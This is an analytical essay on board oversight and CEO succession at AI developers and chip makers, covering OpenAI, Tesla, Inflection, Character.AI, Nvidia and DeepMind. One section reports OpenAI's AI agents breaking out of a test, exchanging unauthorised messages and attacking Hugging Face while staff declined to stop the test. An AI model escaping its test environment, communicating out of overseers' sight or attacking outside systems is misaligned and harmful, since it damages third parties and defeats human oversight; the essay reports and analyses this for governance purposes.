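Several people who might have stood in for Altman left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that his top deputy (Simo), the longtime chief operating officer (Brad Lightcap) and the chief revenue officer had all left within about a month. Axios attributed the changes mainly to strategy, as OpenAI prepared for its stock market listing.

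Brockman took over much of their work. According to Parekh, he took charge of products when Simo went on leave, and later of almost all of the company's commercial side. He reports only to Altman. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported that in August Brockman called Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending. When CNBC asked Brockman about the departures, he said that he and Altman were both constants.

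Chief executives normally choose their own staff, so the board did not have to approve these staffing changes. But a board that takes succession seriously would want to know why so many possible successors were leaving at once. The directors have not said publicly whether they discussed the departures. Brockman has not returned to the board since 2023, so the person who runs OpenAI day to day answers to the directors only through Altman.

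### The donation that employees stopped

Employees restrained Brockman on a matter where the board apparently did not. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that spends against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. In autumn 2026 he told staff that he had no plans to give the second half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as calling the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the reversal to pressure from employees, drawing on their internal Slack messages.

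The money was Brockman's own, so he did not need the board's permission to give it away. The rule that directors must consider only the mission would not have helped either, because it does not explicitly cover lobbying, an omission Not For Private Gain had criticised a year earlier. A board can still tell senior executives that their political spending is harming the organisation, but it is not known whether any director did so.

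In 2023 employees helped defeat the board by threatening to leave. In 2026 they got a concession from the company's second most powerful executive, though probably not because the directors asked them to. OpenAI's employees evidently have a good deal of real authority over its leaders, but the directors can't count on it because employees may use it to protect an executive as well as to restrain one.

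### Three dismissed safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which tests AI models independently, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

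It is not publicly known whether the board or the Safety and Security Committee approved the dismissals, heard of them in advance, or spoke to the researchers afterwards. If OpenAI's account is right, this was a staff matter that directors would not usually handle, but if the researchers are right, the committee lost three of the people most likely to warn it of a problem. The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That should concern the directors whichever account is true, because a hotline is of little use if employees are afraid to voice criticism. The committee could settle part of the question by interviewing the three researchers and saying publicly that it had.

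### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a timeline that Not For Private Gain compiled from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, the agents had been exchanging messages without authorisation since May 12. On June 27 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

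OpenAI has not said whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier warning signs. The committee could have demanded safer testing, since its authority covers the development of models as well as their release. But managers did not understand what was happening, so they could not have told the committee much, and part-time directors without their own staff were unlikely to discover it themselves. The agents did the damage before the committee would normally have decided whether to release the models.

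The committee's role afterwards is somewhat clearer. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. In August, OpenAI promised new safeguards and slowed some of its training. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked for his view.

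California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The 2025 memorandum had left the state free to sue because both sides had reserved their rights in any other litigation. No court has decided whether the allegation is true. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could demand the committee's minutes and emails, which would show what its members knew between May and July.

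### Succession and control before a listing

OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in 2027. In July 2026 it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both of its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). They know how to run large regulated companies, and investors would probably trust their word more than they trusted that of the 2023 directors. Both of their companies are OpenAI customers.

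Public shareholders will probably not gain the power to choose directors when OpenAI lists. Under California's memorandum, the Foundation keeps that power for as long as it holds its Class N shares, and nothing in the document ends it at listing. OpenAI has not confirmed that the Foundation's rights will stay the same after the listing. It also has not said whether the Safety and Security Committee will keep its right of approval, which comes from an unpublished contract.

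A stock market listing would make the cost of dismissing Altman more visible, since investors could start selling within minutes. If his dismissal cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $20 billion of a $200 billion stake, money it could have spent on its mission. Before the recapitalisation, the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2% of the company, so at the late 2023 valuation of $86 billion, the same fall would have cost it less than $0.2 billion, plus whatever it lost in distant future profits. The directors now have a charitable reason to avoid a crisis, even if they have come to doubt the chief executive.

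OpenAI has not published a plan for replacing Altman. Brockman is the obvious candidate in an emergency because he already runs daily operations and the staff know him. If he agreed to take over, losing Altman might do much less harm than in 2023. But Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal that year, and if he did so again, the board would lose both men in one day. To prepare, directors would have to find out beforehand whether he would stay, and line up someone else in case he would not. The old board apparently never asked Murati that question clearly enough. Asking Brockman is also risky because he would probably tell Altman.

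## Chief executives who are hard to replace: Tesla, Inflection and Nvidia

A chief executive whom investors consider irreplaceable can have power over a board without holding most of the votes. Elon Musk threatened to build AI outside his car company, Tesla, unless he got more votes there. In 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive of the AI developer Inflection and most of his staff, and Google did something similar with the chatbot company Character.AI. In November 2026 Jensen Huang suddenly resigned from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and the board took him back 11 days later.

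### Power without a majority of the votes

*Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) argues that some chief executives have power over their boards because investors believe that these executives, and nobody else, can produce superior returns. Directors who share that belief, or know that shareholders hold it, will hesitate to challenge the chief executive's strategy or punish misconduct, even if the belief is wrong. The usual explanations for weak boards are instead that chief executives influence who becomes a director and that scattered shareholders don't bother to object.

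This kind of power has limits. Suppose investors think a company is worth 100 with its present chief executive and 70 with the best available replacement. A board that cares only about shareholders will tolerate anything the chief executive does that costs shareholders less than 30. The chief executive loses this power if the cost rises above 30, or if investors decide that the replacement would do just as well. This gap of 30 is separate from the temporary disruption that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023, and it lasts for as long as the old chief executive would have done better than the new one.

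Independent directors don't solve the problem, because they want the same gain for the shareholders. Hamdani and Kastiel pointed to Uber and WeWork, where sophisticated venture investors failed to restrain the founders. They also warned that shareholders may tolerate conduct that harms other people if it doesn't significantly reduce the company's value. At an AI developer, that could include taking risks with public safety.

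The theory is hard to test because nobody sees how the company would have done under the replacement. Whether a board keeps or dismisses a badly behaved chief executive, one can make the decision fit the theory by assuming that the harm was smaller or larger than the loss from replacing them. Hamdani and Kastiel admitted that no clear test separates a superstar from a chief executive who is simply good at the job, and gave this as one reason for caution about special legal rules for superstars.

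### Musk's demand at Tesla

In January 2024 Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products outside Tesla. He owned about 13% of the company at the time, having sold many shares to buy X, then called Twitter. He said that 25% would give him influence but still allow others to overrule him. In October 2025 he told investors that they should be able to fire him if he went "insane".

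Tesla's directors had reason to take the threat seriously, because Musk had founded a separate AI company, xAI, in 2023. In June 2024 CNBC reported that he had told Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of AI chips reserved for Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn them on, so they would have sat in a warehouse.

Two weeks after Musk's demand, a court cancelled a 2018 pay award, worth up to about $56 billion, that would have given him many more Tesla shares. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, held that Musk had controlled Tesla for the purposes of the award, although he owned only about 22% of it. She drew on Hamdani and Kastiel's idea of the superstar chief executive. Tesla had also told shareholders that key directors were independent when they were not. The defendants therefore had to prove that the award was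 entirely fair, and they failed.

Shareholders approved the award again in June 2024, but McCormick still refused to reinstate it. *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (2025) summarised her reasons as flaws in the board's process and disclosure. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award. It held that cancelling the award was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and it granted $1 in damages to the shareholder who had sued. The court did not decide whether Musk had controlled Tesla.

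By then Tesla's shareholders had approved an even larger award.

| | 2018 award | 2025 award |
|---|---|---|
| Shares on offer | Options on about 304 million, adjusted for later splits | About 424 million |
| Stages | 12 | 12 |
| Company value needed for the first and last stage | $100 billion and $650 billion | $2 trillion and $8.5 trillion |
| Other targets | Revenue and adjusted profit | Cars, driving-software subscriptions, robots, robotaxis and adjusted profit |
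| Shareholder vote | About 73% in favour, without Musk's shares | More than 75% in favour, with Musk's shares |

The 2025 award could be worth about $1 trillion and add roughly 12 percentage points to Musk's stake, which would bring him close to the 25% he had asked for. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders that the company could lose Musk if they voted no. Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted against the award, partly because it thought the award did too little about key-person risk. Musk's own shares, about 15% of the total, counted in the vote, but most of the other votes must also have been in favour.

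To earn the last two stages of the award, Musk must help draw up a plan for choosing a future chief executive. But the earlier of those stages requires Tesla to be worth $7.5 trillion, about five times its value at the time of the vote, and a board worried about losing Musk needs a successor long before then.

Tesla supports Hamdani and Kastiel's argument, but not conclusively. Musk held far less than a majority of the shares, and shareholders still approved an enormous award after the board told them he might leave. But he was the largest individual shareholder, his brother was a director, and McCormick had found close ties between him and other directors. A friendly board might have made the same offer to a less admired chief executive.

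Tesla's shareholders approved the award to keep Musk at the company, but it did not bring all of his AI work back to Tesla. He kept xAI, and in January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in it.

### How Microsoft hired Inflection's staff

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022 as a public benefit corporation. Its main product was the chatbot Pi. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft, at a valuation of $4 billion.

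On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, would run a new division called Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees followed them. Microsoft also agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million. According to The Information, about $620 million was for a licence to use Inflection's models, and $30 million was for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring.

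Inflection reportedly used the money to repay investors, with early ones due 1.5 times their investment and later ones 1.1 times. Some of this must have come from sources other than the fee, since 1.1 times $1.3 billion is already $1.43 billion. Hoffman said all the investors would have a good outcome. He was on the boards of both Microsoft and Inflection, so he had an interest on both sides.

Most of Inflection's staff now worked for Microsoft, but the directors kept their full formal authority. The board still had the company, its name and its models, because the licence was not exclusive. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

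Microsoft could hire Inflection's staff without the board approval and stockholder vote that a conventional merger would have required. California, where Inflection was based, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Inflection's board could still refuse to license the models or threaten to sue, and Microsoft paid the company $650 million to give up both options. If the directors had turned the money down, Inflection might have lost its staff anyway. Microsoft had used the same kind of leverage four months earlier, when it offered to hire OpenAI's staff.

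In September 2024 Britain's competition authority ruled that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and licensing of its technology together counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Such reviews protect customers and rivals, but they don't help a board keep its staff or protect the public benefit named in a company's charter. Inflection was still a public benefit corporation after the deal, but Suleyman and his team now worked for Microsoft, which is not one.

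### Character.AI after its founders left

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters. In August 2024 they returned to Google with some of their researchers. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to Character.AI's technology and bought out its investors. Most Character.AI employees stayed, and the company's general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. Character.AI said it would rely more on other companies' models.

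Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company said a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is a little over 1% of what Google reportedly paid in 2024, though Google paid for the founders, some of the researchers and a licence rather than the platform.

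There is no good evidence that the founders' departure ruined Character.AI. The company also faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. The best-known case concerned a 14-year-old boy who died in February 2024, six months before the founders left, so their departure can't have caused his death. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. Character.AI expressed sorrow over his death and said it had added safety measures. In November 2025 it barred minors from open-ended chats, and presumably lost users as a result. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle the mother's case and several others.

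Losing the founders may still have made it harder to recover from these problems. If the company had kept its best researchers, it might have built a safer or cheaper product. But investors had no reason to save the company, because Google had already paid them through the deal.

### Huang's resignation from Nvidia

Jensen Huang had run Nvidia since he co-founded it in 1993. He owned less than 4% of its shares, so he could not have outvoted the other shareholders, but his position inside the company was much stronger. Kahn (2026) reported in *Incompetent or pragmatic?* that as many as 60 people answered directly to him. In *‘Stay, with less’* (Lin, 2026), Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, said this flat structure had kept potential successors from emerging.

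Nvidia's board also depended on Huang. It had no chair, and Huang and the lead independent director, Stephen Neal, set the agendas for its meetings. Managers prepared the information the directors received. Three of the 11 directors, including Huang, had served since 1993. Nvidia classed every director except Huang as independent, but Pozner argued that people who had become billionaires through the company and worked with him for decades could not act as outsiders.

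On November 8, 2026, Huang acknowledged that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The woman was Alice Huang, a businesswoman who is not related to him. U.S. officials reportedly suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China has denied trying to entrap him, and the Justice Department said that month that it had reached no conclusion about her. Huang later told lawmakers he did not believe she was a spy, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

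The board opened an investigation while expressing confidence in Huang. Four days later, Nvidia announced that he had resigned as chief executive, president and director. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her old job. Harvey Jones, a longtime director, became Nvidia's first chair. The board began searching for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. It had no formal succession plan, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026).

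On November 17 Jones told investors that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". In *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*, Kahl (2026) quoted Jones as saying that Huang had resigned after disclosing behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The share price then fell sharply. Employees, investors and other technology executives, including Musk, supported a petition for Huang's return, and he said he would be honoured to come back if the company asked.

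The directors voted unanimously to reinstate him and announced it on November 23, ending the search for a successor. Kress went back to being only chief financial officer. Although its own investigation had not finished, Nvidia said the board was satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior levels of the U.S. government, was confident he posed no national security risk.

President Donald Trump claimed much of the credit. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said, according to Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. They wrote that he declined to say whether he had called into the board meeting, but Kahn reported that he told CNBC he had dialled into one to argue for Huang. The directors had other reasons to change their minds, including the share price and the petition, so Trump's claim doesn't establish that he acted as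 a shadow board. Nvidia also depends on government permission to sell advanced chips abroad, so a president's opinion of its chief executive has some commercial importance.

Governance experts disagreed about the decision. Umesh Ramakrishnan, of the executive search firm Kingsley Gate, told Kahn that the board had advertised its incompetence by reversing itself within six days. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thought the directors had done their duty, since their job is to create long-term value for shareholders and the market had reacted very well. His argument is close to the law's view of an ordinary company, but he relies heavily on a single morning's share price. The directors also can't use a rise in that price to predict what their unfinished investigation will find.

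*Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026) reports critics' view that the reversal left the board nearly powerless, which is probably too strong. The directors kept Jones as chair, created a committee of independent directors to oversee exports and national security, and began looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee. These steps give them sources of information besides Huang. But he now knows that they let him go, saw the consequences, and asked him back, so a second threat to remove him would be much less credible.

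### What Nvidia's share price measured

Readers may be tempted to estimate Huang's value to Nvidia from its share price. The table gives the main prices. The three marked "about" are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

| Moment | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Last close before the resignation was announced | About $174 | |
| Low at the open, November 12 | About $149 | Down 14% |
| Close, November 12 | $166.19 | Down 4.3% from the previous close |
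| Last close before his return | About $124 | Down 25% since November 12 |
| Open, November 23 | $165.57 | Up 33% |

The figures for November 12 come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Nvidia was worth roughly $4 trillion, so the estimated loss to shareholders from Huang's exit was well over $500 billion at the opening price but less than $200 billion at the close, though nothing about his abilities had changed during the day. When he returned 11 days later, the shares opened slightly below their close on the day Nvidia announced his exit.

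Such figures are hard to trust partly because investors expected Huang's exit. Reports that the board might remove him had appeared beforehand, and the shares had fallen 4.3% on the Monday after he acknowledged the affair. The share price therefore reflected some of the cost of losing him before he left. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) noted that the shares had been falling since their October record, which made it hard to separate the effect of his exit from that of wider doubts about AI companies' valuations.

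Investors were also reacting to the scandal itself. JPMorgan's analysts thought it had increased the risk of tighter limits on chip sales to China, which would have hurt Nvidia whether Huang stayed or left. A general market decline can't explain the early losses, because EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) found that Nvidia fell over five trading days while the main indexes rose. On November 12, shares of the chip companies AMD and Broadcom each gained more than 5%, so investors seem to have expected Nvidia's rivals to benefit.

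The rise on his return has a similar problem. Let H be the share price with Huang back, N the price if investors knew he would never return, and q the probability they gave to his return just before the announcement. The price at that moment was

P = qH + (1 − q)N.

With P = $124 and H = $166, the value of having Huang back, H − N, is $42 a share if investors had given up on his return (q = 0). If they had thought it as likely as not (q = 0.5), N is $82 and H − N is $84. The same jump in price could mean that Huang accounted for a quarter of Nvidia's value or half of it. Both estimates assume that the price rose only because Huang was returning, but investors also learned from the announcement that the president supported Nvidia's leadership and that the turmoil on the board might be over.

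These prices measure what investors believed about Huang, which may differ a lot from what he contributes. But the directors' immediate problem was what investors believed. In Hamdani and Kastiel's terms, the directors had perhaps thought on November 12 that the scandal would do more damage than losing him. By November 20 they knew from the market that investors disagreed. Nobody will know whether a year of good results under Kress would have changed investors' minds.

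### Studies of absent and replaced leaders

Researchers can get better evidence by studying many companies at once. The main difficulty is that chief executives rarely leave at random. Companies in trouble dismiss their leaders, and successful leaders get better offers, so simply comparing a company before and after a departure mixes the leader's effect with the effect of whatever caused the exit.

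In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) matched Danish companies to their chief executives' hospital records and studied how each company performed while its chief executive was temporarily absent. The absences reduced profitability and affected investment. The effects were larger in growing companies, family-controlled companies, companies with younger chief executives, and industries that depend on skilled people. The researchers found no similar effect when other senior executives went to hospital.

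The study suggests that the chief executives of AI developers matter more than most, because these companies are growing fast and depend on skilled people. But the typical Danish company in the study was small, and a small company can suffer badly when the only person who signs contracts is in hospital. Those chief executives also usually came back, so their boards had no reason to appoint someone else. The study therefore shows that an unplanned absence harms a company, but not how OpenAI or Nvidia would do after a year under a well-chosen successor.

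Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied permanent replacements using data on founders who left venture-backed startups. In a simple comparison, startups that replaced their founders did worse. But investors are more likely to replace a founder when a startup is already struggling, so even a good replacement could look harmful.

To separate the two effects, Ewens and Marx used changes that 14 U.S. states made to their non-compete laws between 1995 and 2016. Non-compete agreements stop people from leaving to work for a competitor. When a state enforces them more strictly, fewer outside executives are free to take over a startup, so investors replace fewer founders. The legal changes were unrelated to any particular founder's ability. Using only the replacements that the laws made easier or harder, the researchers found that replacing founders improved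 performance.

The method assumes that non-compete laws affect startups' success mainly through founder replacement. The laws could also affect it in other ways, such as by making engineers harder to hire, and researchers can only partly rule that out. The result describes founders whose replacement depended on whether a suitable outsider was available, and investors were probably undecided about them. By contrast, many of Musk's and Huang's investors would not have replaced them with anyone.

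The two studies are compatible, because a company can lose money while its chief executive is unexpectedly away and still do better after its board chooses a successor. Together they suggest that preparation matters a great deal, and that directors of young AI companies should be somewhat sceptical when told that a founder is irreplaceable. Neither study measured safety or a public mission, which a successor chosen for commercial results might value less than the founder did.

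### Successors, retention terms and key-person clauses

The usual first remedy is to name an emergency successor in advance. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have a policy on emergency succession, but Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade, has no equivalent rule. Beyond choosing a name, the board needs to know that the successor would take the job, could run the company for months, and would be acceptable to customers and senior staff. It can test some of this by having the successor present results to investors, or run the company while the chief executive takes a long holiday.

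Nvidia quickly found an interim chief executive in Kress, who knew the company well, but investors had never had a reason to think of her as Huang's successor. Petrone (2026), in *Jensen Huang was gone for 11 days*, called the episode a succession test that the board failed, and wrote, "A CEO nobody can replace is a CEO nobody can refuse." A chief executive usually decides which deputies get important work, so one who wants to stay indispensable can divide responsibilities among many people. Huang divided them among 60, though perhaps for quite different reasons. The board may have to insist on a deputy while it is still on good terms with the chief executive.

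Companies also try to keep important people with retention terms, such as shares that they lose if they leave early, but a rich rival can compensate them for what they give up. These terms also give the chief executive a reason to ask for more each time, as happened at Tesla. Non-compete agreements are stronger where courts enforce them, but Ewens and Marx's results suggest that they also stop a company from hiring other companies' executives as replacements.

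Retaining the people below the chief executive may be more useful. If Inflection's senior researchers had had good reasons to stay, Suleyman's departure would have harmed the company much less. Their retention terms would need to apply whether or not the chief executive stayed. Otherwise, a loyal deputy could collect the money and still threaten to leave when the board dismissed the chief executive.

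Investors and lenders sometimes protect themselves with a key-person clause, which lets them stop providing money or demand early repayment if a named person leaves. This can weaken the board, because dismissing that person can set off a financial crisis. If a company owes $500 million under a loan with such a clause, its chief executive can remind the directors that dismissing him might make the whole sum due. A board can reduce the danger by negotiating time, say six months, to appoint an acceptable successor, or by excluding dismissals for misconduct from the clause.

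Key-person insurance typically pays only when someone dies or becomes disabled. It would not have paid Inflection when Suleyman joined Microsoft, or Tesla if Musk had taken his AI work elsewhere, and it would not pay Nvidia if Huang resigned.

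## Google's promises of independent oversight for DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in London in 2010. When they sold it to Google in January 2014, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. The founders later spent years seeking a separate legal structure for DeepMind, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Unlike the two colleagues to whom Altman had made his promise, DeepMind's founders were relying on a company that owned their laboratory and could replace its directors.

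### The ethics board

The public learned of the ethics board through a leak to The Information, according to The Guardian. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered what worried DeepMind enough to insist on one. DeepMind's leaders later confirmed the board's existence and cited it as a way of leading on AI ethics. But three years after the sale, they still would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. The Guardian had asked several times and received only one answer on the record.

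The founders reportedly had a written promise, which the journalist Hal Hodson described in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created", as 9to5Google quoted the article. According to Futurism, Hassabis and his original team, not Google, controlled the board.

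On paper this was a remarkable concession, since Google had paid for a company whose most valuable future product it would not control. But Hodson's account of the contract relied on an unnamed person familiar with the deal. The reported terms would also have been hard to apply, because the board's control would begin only once DeepMind had built AGI, and people disagree about what counts as AGI. Google could have called each new system an ordinary product, and the founders would have had to prove otherwise.

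Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk gave a less flattering account. Isaacson wrote that Google's co-founder Larry Page had agreed to a safety council with Musk as a member, and that it met only once, at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Page, Hassabis, Reid Hoffman and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, attended. Musk concluded that the council was worthless, but he is not a neutral source, since he went on to co-found OpenAI as a rival to Google. The council in Isaacson's account included outsiders and Google's leaders, while the board in Hodson's belonged to DeepMind's founders. They may have been different bodies, or one body whose membership changed. There is no public record of either one making a decision.

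### The attempt to separate

Parmy Olson revealed in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that the separation talks had ended. DeepMind's senior managers, who had negotiated for years, told staff in late April that Google had called off the talks, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Singh (2021) noted in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on.

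DeepMind's managers had proposed several designs, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofits use. Olson's 2024 book, *Supremacy*, describes a version the founders called a "global interest company". They thought powerful AI should not belong to a single corporation.

The two designs would have given DeepMind very different protection. In a partial spin-out, Google would have given up some of its shares, but it could still have chosen the directors if it had kept a majority. British nonprofits are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. Google could not have controlled such a company through shares, but it also could not have collected dividends from it or sold it.

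Under either design, the division of board seats would have mattered less than who could change it. If Google and DeepMind had each named the same number of directors, and independent directors held the deciding votes, the independent directors could have sided with DeepMind against releasing a dangerous system. But DeepMind was a British company, and under the Companies Act 2006 a simple majority of shareholders' votes can remove a director, even if the company has agreed otherwise with that director. Founders can protect themselves with shares that carry extra votes on removal, but DeepMind's founders had already sold their shares and would have had to persuade Google to give them this protection.

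Olson's sources had a simple explanation for Google's refusal to give DeepMind more independence. Google was paying for DeepMind's large losses and badly wanted commercial products in return, as *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* also reports. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 showed a loss of about £477 million, and its parent company waived a debt of £1.1 billion that year. An independent DeepMind would have needed another funder, or a promise from Google to keep funding a laboratory it no longer controlled. OpenAI found an outside investor in Microsoft, but reportedly had to give it a veto over mergers.

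Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, attributes more of the story to personalities and competition. According to a book review on the forum LessWrong, Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics board. Mallaby concluded that the incentives for caution collapsed once consumers embraced ChatGPT. Hassabis told him that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". The Journal's report instead presented the failed talks as part of large technology companies' effort to tighten their control of AI research.

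The timing favours the Journal's explanation for why the talks ended, because Google called them off about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Competition better explains why nobody revived the plan. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, and the merger made a separation much harder.

The new review board is difficult to reconcile with the 2014 agreement as Hodson described it. The two could coexist if Google's executives reviewed current work while the founders kept their claim to any future AGI. But the executives would then have had authority over everything DeepMind was doing, because AGI did not yet exist.

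### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind's most serious public experiment with outside oversight was much smaller. In February 2016 it set up DeepMind Health and recruited nine unpaid independent reviewers for it. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with acute kidney injury. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind records of 1.6 million patients, and many people worried that Google would get them. In Suleyman and King's *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (2017), Suleyman said DeepMind had wanted reviewers who "could be angry and critical".

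Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the review panel. The reviewers could look at anything except confidential patient data, and DeepMind gave them a budget to hire their own experts. They signed no confidentiality agreements and could tell the press what they found. Huppert writes in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that their only firm obligation was to publish an annual report, and that DeepMind had no say over its contents.

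The reviewers used these powers to hire a security company, which examined everything from the app's code to the data centre. They published its full report, which listed a few minor flaws. They also commissioned a legal opinion on the agreement with the Royal Free. As far as Huppert could recall, they did not tell DeepMind beforehand whom they had chosen. The opinion concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. Britain's Information Commissioner later found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, but agreed that DeepMind had acted only as its data processor.

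The reviewers were well informed but lacked what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the reverse of OpenAI's board in 2023. They could embarrass DeepMind Health but could not stop a project or replace a manager. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) agreed that the company's head of applied AI, a post Suleyman held, would make the final decision on each new reviewer. It also agreed to give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything except the annual report. Reviewers would receive £6,157 a year, too little to deter many people from criticizing the company.

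Huppert wrote that the reviewers had a right to information from DeepMind Health, but that Alphabet, Google's parent company, would not share its plans with them because they had no confidentiality agreements. This left them poorly informed about the company that would decide their future.

In their June 2018 report, DeepMind Health's independent reviewers asked how far it could protect itself if Alphabet told it to break a promise, and whether a new chief executive could undo what the current one had agreed. They urged DeepMind Health to find ways to make its public commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners, even where the law did not require this.

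That November, DeepMind announced that Google would take over the health unit, and the panel closed. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, the official reason was that the panel had been a governance structure for a British entity, and the unit was now joining a global effort. Huppert wrote that DeepMind's core research team took back the research, Google Health took the products, and neither used an equivalent panel.

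There is no evidence that Google moved the unit to get rid of the reviewers. A small British team that wanted to sell software to hospitals worldwide had ordinary reasons to join a larger one. But nobody had to dismiss the reviewers or answer their criticism, because their role ended with the unit they were reviewing. The hospitals were in a stronger position because their contracts limited how DeepMind could use patient data, and they could enforce those limits themselves.

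Huppert still called the panel an excellent experiment with mixed results. It had improved the unit's work with patients and its use of clinical evidence, but he thought it had lacked the time and public profile to earn much trust. He also asked why the public should accept reviewers chosen in this way as its representatives.

### Google's external council

Google's own attempt at outside oversight was much shorter-lived. In March 2019 Google announced an external council to advise on the responsible development of AI, including military uses and biased algorithms. The council had no power to block a project. It would have had eight members and met four times that year, according to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019). Piper doubted that unpaid members could learn enough about Google's AI work in four meetings to supervise it.

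Google cancelled the council after just over a week, before it had met. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member had resigned. Google said the council could not work as intended in the current environment and that it would go "back to the drawing board".

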